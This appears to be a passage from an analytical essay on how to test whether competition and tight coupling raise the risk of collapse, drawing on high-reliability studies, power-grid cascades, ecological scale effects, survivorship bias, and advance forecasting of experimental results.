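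The reply also illustrates Hopkins's complaint. One group of experts classifies air traffic control as tightly coupled and safe, while another classifies it as loosely coupled and therefore safe. Safety records can't settle the dispute as long as each side can classify a system after seeing its record.

Dulac and colleagues also question the definition of high reliability. One proposal was to call an organisation highly reliable if it could have had a catastrophe tens of thousands of times and did not. An organisation that handles 100 landings a day could meet this definition despite one fatal crash every year, because it would still avoid more than 36,000 others. They recommend comparing accident rates for a given activity over the same period, and note that the rate for carrier landings is relatively high.

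They are equally critical of Perrow. They agree with him that backup devices can make things worse. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But adding backups is only one way to improve safety. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen the links between its parts. Lifeboats save passengers even if nobody foresaw why the ship would sink. Accidents would then be inevitable only in systems that people choose to leave complex and tightly coupled.

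Aircraft carriers, air traffic controllers and firefighters have no commercial rivals who could take their work by cutting corners. Of everything known about these safe organisations, this is the most relevant to the claim about competition. Dulac and colleagues observe that safety was their only or main goal, at least in peacetime, while most organisations have to trade it off against something else. NASA flew its Space Shuttle under pressure to justify its budget with frequent launches, which left less time for maintenance and tests. Before the Columbia accident, its Shuttle staff were given screensavers that counted down to a construction deadline.

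The high-reliability studies therefore provide little evidence about strong competition. The systems they examined survived with weak competition and either tight coupling, as the studies report, or loose coupling, as Dulac and colleagues argue. None of them combined strong competition with tight coupling, which is the combination that matters most for the claim.

### Looking for all four combinations in one industry

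Refineries might provide that combination. The number of rival suppliers they face varies by region, and large storage tanks between a refinery's units give it more time to deal with a fault. Researchers could group refineries by number of rivals and hours of storage, using records from before the accident count begins, and compare accidents per unit of fuel produced.

The main difficulty would be the small number of refineries. Suppose 70 refineries split evenly among the four combinations and each has a 10 per cent chance of a serious accident during the study. The 95 per cent interval for the interaction effect would extend about 28 percentage points either side of the estimate, compared with 12 in the experiment with 95 runs per cell.

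The refineries are also unlikely to split evenly among the four groups. If competition leads managers to cut storage, most refineries with many rivals will have little storage, and most with few rivals will have plenty. With 30 refineries in each of these two common groups and five in each of the others, the interval widens to about 40 points either way. Adding refineries from other countries would help fill the two small groups, provided researchers measured storage the same way everywhere and every country recorded accidents equally carefully.

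## Judging what a small experiment says about a large system

Nobody has a sample of civilisations to compare, and even a whole country's refineries may be too few to reveal an interaction. Applying the claim to a large system therefore means reasoning from small ones, and size often changes the answer. Englund and Cooper (2003), in *Scale effects and extrapolation in ecological experiments*, gathered ten papers in which researchers gave plankton the same treatment, such as extra nutrients or predators, in containers of different sizes. Six of the 22 effects changed direction with size. Ten of the other 16 changed by a factor of about two or more for each tenfold increase in the container's depth or width. Chance may explain some of the reversals, because many of the experiments were small. But effects grew with size as often as they shrank, so there is no standard correction.

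### What changes as a system grows

| Change with size | Effect on the risk of total collapse |
|---|---|
| Some agent is more likely to fail first | Raises it |
| More survivors share the load of each failure | Lowers it, if the load spreads widely |
| There are more kinds of agent | Lowers it, unless they all need the same thing |
| There are more places to recover from | Lowers it, unless one failure can reach them all |
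| Rules and institutions can respond to danger | Lowers it, if they act faster than the damage spreads |

The café examples showed the first two changes, since the larger group had more first failures but fewer collapses. The second change depends on how many agents share a failed agent's load, which may have little to do with how many agents are in the system. If a café closes in a city of 1,000 and its customers walk only to the three nearest, each of those three takes on as many extra customers as it would in a group of four.

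When the load does spread widely, a large system is safer up to a point and then fails suddenly. With a capacity of 1.3 and q = 1, ten cafés collapse if three close on the same day, and 1,000 collapse if 231 do. If hard times raise each café's chance of closing from 20 to 25 per cent, the risk of total collapse rises from 32 to 47 per cent for the ten cafés, but from under 1 to about 92 per cent for the thousand. *The equal load-sharing model of cascade failures in power grids* (Scala and De Sanctis Lucentini, 2015) also reports that larger grids break down more abruptly.

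A large cascade is also less likely to stop halfway. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid and the Motter and Lai model* (2020) explains that more parts fail at each step in a larger network, and the cascade ends only if none of them overloads another. If each failing part has a 50% chance of overloading no other part, a cascade with one failing part has a 50% chance of ending at the next step. With ten failing parts, the chance is about one in 1,000.

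A large system usually benefits from greater diversity, which a small experiment can miss. In some Michigan streams, a parasite reduced the dominant species of grazing caddisfly, and several competing species appeared that had been too rare to detect. When researchers removed the dominant species from small plots, these competitors did not appear. Englund and Cooper suggest that the plots were too small to contain them or to attract them from elsewhere. An experiment that small makes the loss of a dominant species look worse than it is.

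Large areas also tend to have more refuges from which a population can spread again. Schmachtenberger would reply that global supply chains remove this advantage, but whether he is right depends on how many regions could feed and run themselves if those chains broke.

Institutions can help a large system without removing its worst failures. In *Does size matter?*, Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2014) simulated power grids in which demand keeps rising and engineers strengthen the lines involved in each blackout. They compared one grid of 1,600 nodes with 16 separate grids of 100. The single grid had fewer blackouts, and the average blackout cut off about the same share of the power, but very large blackouts were much more common. Carreras and colleagues attribute this pattern to opposing forces that keep such systems close to their limits. In these grids, rising demand uses up the capacity that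 the engineers add.

Institutions also need time to respond. Cooper, Willcock and Dearing (2020), in *Regime shifts occur disproportionately faster in larger ecosystems*, compared 42 ecosystems that had changed to a lasting new state. Larger ones took longer to change, but doubling the area added only about 17 per cent to the time. They estimate that the change would take 49 years in an ecosystem the size of the Amazon (95 per cent interval 10 to 260) and 15 years in one the size of the Caribbean reefs, which cover less than a two-hundredth of the area. These figures are for changes already under way and don't measure how likely a change is to start. Cooper and colleagues suspect that size slows collapse more in social systems than in ecosystems, but they have too few cases to test this.

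### Same mechanism, same ratios

A result carries over from a small system to a large one if the same mechanism operates in both and the ratios that govern it lie in the same range. The small system can be unrealistic in every other way. In *Mechanistic Analogy*, Drake and Kramer (2011) similarly argue that all experiments lack realism, and that a small ecological experiment is sound if its essential properties match those of the natural system.

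Engineers use this principle when they test model ships. The turbulence around a hull depends on its speed times its length, divided by the viscosity of the water. A model a tenth as long therefore has to move ten times as fast in the same water to match the turbulence. In an ecological case described by Englund and Cooper, Huisman and colleagues calculated how to reproduce a deep lake in a tank a tenth as deep. The water has to be ten times as cloudy and the mixing coefficient a hundredth as large. The algae then become denser, but the outcome of their competition stays the same. In another case, voles and grouse used habitat patches in similar ways when the patches were similar in size relative to each animal's home range.

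An experimenter who ignores the ratio can draw the wrong conclusion, as the power grids show. Carreras and colleagues measured risk on the assumption that doubling the power lost in a blackout quadruples its cost. When an overloaded line had a 3.7 per cent chance of failing, a connected grid was less risky than separate 100-node grids up to about 1,000 nodes, and riskier beyond that. Someone who tested only grids of 200 and 400 nodes would have concluded that connecting grids makes them safer.

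Connection helped most at about 230 nodes when an overloaded line had a 7.5 per cent chance of failing, and at about 1,900 nodes when the chance was 0.9 per cent. The best size multiplied by the chance of failure stayed between about 12 and 17 across all the values tested, so this product is a reasonable candidate for the governing ratio. If it is, a test grid with 100 nodes and a 10 per cent chance of failure can stand in for a real grid with 1,000 nodes and a 1 per cent chance, but a 100-node grid built from the same lines as the real one can't.

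Petersen, Kemp and colleagues, who ran experiments on coastal ecosystems in tanks of different sizes, distinguish effects of scale that also occur in nature from those that the enclosure creates. When human participants rush to take everything in the last round of a session, the experimental setup creates that effect, so it is not evidence of how a community that expects to continue would behave.

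### Applying the test to bacteria that poison their surroundings

In the experiment by Ratzke and colleagues, pairs of bacteria with rich food often poisoned their shared liquid and died. The mechanism is partly the same when companies pollute the air or water they share, since growth damages something that everyone needs. But a monopoly can pollute too, so rivalry may not be the cause.

At least three ratios govern the result:

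| Ratio | Bacteria in rich food | Companies sharing air or water |
|---|---|---|
| Damage done, divided by the damage that would be fatal | Above 1 in the pairs that died | Differs between pollutants, and growth can raise it |
| Time until the damage is fatal, divided by the time needed to respond | Close to 0, since they died within days and could not agree to stop | Often above 1 if the harm is visible and a regulator can act |
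| Share of the surroundings that the damage reaches | All of it | A river for some pollutants, the whole world for others |

The bacterial result therefore does not apply to polluting companies in general, though it may apply to a pollutant that spreads worldwide and does fatal damage before anyone notices.

### When nobody can check the large system

Physicists have a similar problem with black holes, which some study through laboratory systems that obey similar equations. *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (2016) points out that even an ordinary experiment needs an argument that the laboratory system represents the one outside it. Researchers who squeeze and heat iron to learn about the Earth's core rely on such an argument, though a fairly safe one. *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (2018) is more sceptical, and argues that the black-hole experiments face a special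 difficulty because nobody can access the real system.

A civilisation is just as hard to experiment on, but systems of intermediate size are easier. An experimenter could run the café street with 5, 10 and 20 agents, use the results to predict what happens with 100, and then test the prediction. If it fails, some important ratio is probably missing. A correct prediction would justify more trust in the result, although a reversal like the one at 1,000 nodes could still occur above the largest size tested.

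Experiments with AI agents avoid one source of doubt because they can use the same programs that companies release. Some AI safety researchers give this as one reason to run large experiments with many agents. They also argue that AI's effect on society depends on both the agents' properties and how the agents interact, but safety research has concentrated on the properties. Simple mathematical models may miss patterns that appear only in large, detailed systems, but an experiment can show which patterns deserve a theory. For example, experimenters could test whether agents do better as a group when they can make binding commitments.

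The main worry about this proposal is that results from short, simple experiments may not generalise to the real world, which is complex and keeps changing as companies add more agents to it. Experimenters can try only a tiny fraction of the possible starting conditions. They could make the setting more realistic by giving the agents internet access, but that could be dangerous with capable agents. Some assumptions about what carries over to the real world may remain untestable, so these experiments are better suited to finding dangers and comparing rules than to estimating the chance that a society collapses.

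### What Earth's long survival shows

Rönn argues that life's survival through billions of years of constant competition is weaker evidence against the claim than it looks, because only survivors can observe such a record. He compares it to studying the damage on bombers that returned from a raid, which doesn't show where the lost ones were hit.

His thought experiment has ten billion sealed rooms, each with its own ecosystem. In every generation, a sixth of the surviving rooms die out because a greedy trait appears and uses up their resources. After 126 generations, about one room is left. If its inhabitants applied the rule of three to their 126 generations without an extinction, they would put the risk at no more than about 2.4 per cent per generation, when it is about 17 per cent. Their estimate is too low because only survivors can make it, and survivors will find no extinction in their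 own record, whatever the risk was.

The argument weakens the evidence from Earth's history, but it is not evidence that life is fragile. If the risk were 1 per cent per generation, about 2.8 billion rooms would survive instead of one, so far more observers would exist. Philosophers disagree about whether people should therefore treat their own existence as evidence that the risk is low. The argument applies most strongly to disasters that leave nobody behind, because people can count the empires that fell and the mass extinctions that life survived. It does not apply to an experimenter, who can count the empty rooms from outside.

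One of the strongest objections, according to a reply below the essay that appears to be Rönn's, is that a greedy mutant can hardly kill all life if life is diverse enough. The Lotka–Volterra competition equations suggest that the surviving populations will settle down again. With five equal agents and a = 0.5, the loss of three lets the other two double in size, which brings their combined size to 80 per cent of the original total.

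That recovery depends on the equations' assumption that the food supply stays intact however many agents die. If a fishery's stock falls below the point where it can recover, the surviving crews cannot rebuild. The objection therefore applies mainly to disasters that kill competitors without destroying the resource they share. Experimenters could test the objection by continuing some runs after a partial collapse and recording how often the survivors recover.

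### How far one result should move a forecast

Suppose someone gives a 30 per cent chance to the claim that competition and tight coupling together greatly raise the risk of collapse in large systems. An experiment with ten agents then finds an interaction. This person thinks the finding had a probability of 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the claim is true becomes

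0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.24 / 0.52 ≈ 46%

This assumes that the small system is informative about large ones. Suppose there is only an even chance that it is, and that otherwise the finding has a probability of 0.6 whether or not the claim is true. The probability of the finding is then the average of 0.8 and 0.6, or 0.7, if the claim is true, and the average of 0.4 and 0.6, or 0.5, if it is false. The forecast rises only to 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.35), or 37.5 per cent. The same doubt also limits how much a negative result should count:

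| | Forecast if the interaction appears | Forecast if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Small system certainly informative | 46% | 12.5% |
| Even chance that it is informative | 37.5% | 20% |

More runs cannot remove this limit. A perfect experiment would always give the right answer if the small system were informative about the large one, but otherwise either result would be equally likely. If there is an even chance that the small system is informative, a positive result would raise the forecast from 30 to only 56 per cent. After a reasonable number of runs, money may be better spent on matching the large system's ratios or testing a second size.

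### Collecting forecasts before the runs

The answer depends on the 0.8 and the 0.4, which are easy to adjust once the result is known. A supporter of the claim who sees no interaction can say that ten agents were never going to show one, and a sceptic who sees one can say that everybody expected it. DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019), in *Predict science to improve science*, recommend collecting forecasts in advance, partly so that researchers can compare the result with what people actually expected. A finding of no effect becomes more interesting if most forecasters predicted a large one, which may make it easier to publish. Forecasts can also help researchers decide which treatments to test.

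Before the experiment, supporters and sceptics should each estimate how likely an interaction is to appear if the claim holds for large systems, how likely it is if the claim fails, and how likely the small system is to be informative. A supporter who answers 0.8, 0.4 and 0.5 has agreed to lower a 30 per cent forecast that the claim holds to 20 per cent if no interaction appears. If someone's first two estimates are the same, the result cannot change that person's mind, and the experimenter can look for a better design before running it.

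In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 social science projects, 66 of which had results. The average forecast predicted the real effects quite well, but forecasters tended to expect effects that were too large, and the more confident forecasters were less accurate. Collapse experiments may differ from those studies, but it would be prudent to plan enough runs to detect a smaller effect than people predict.
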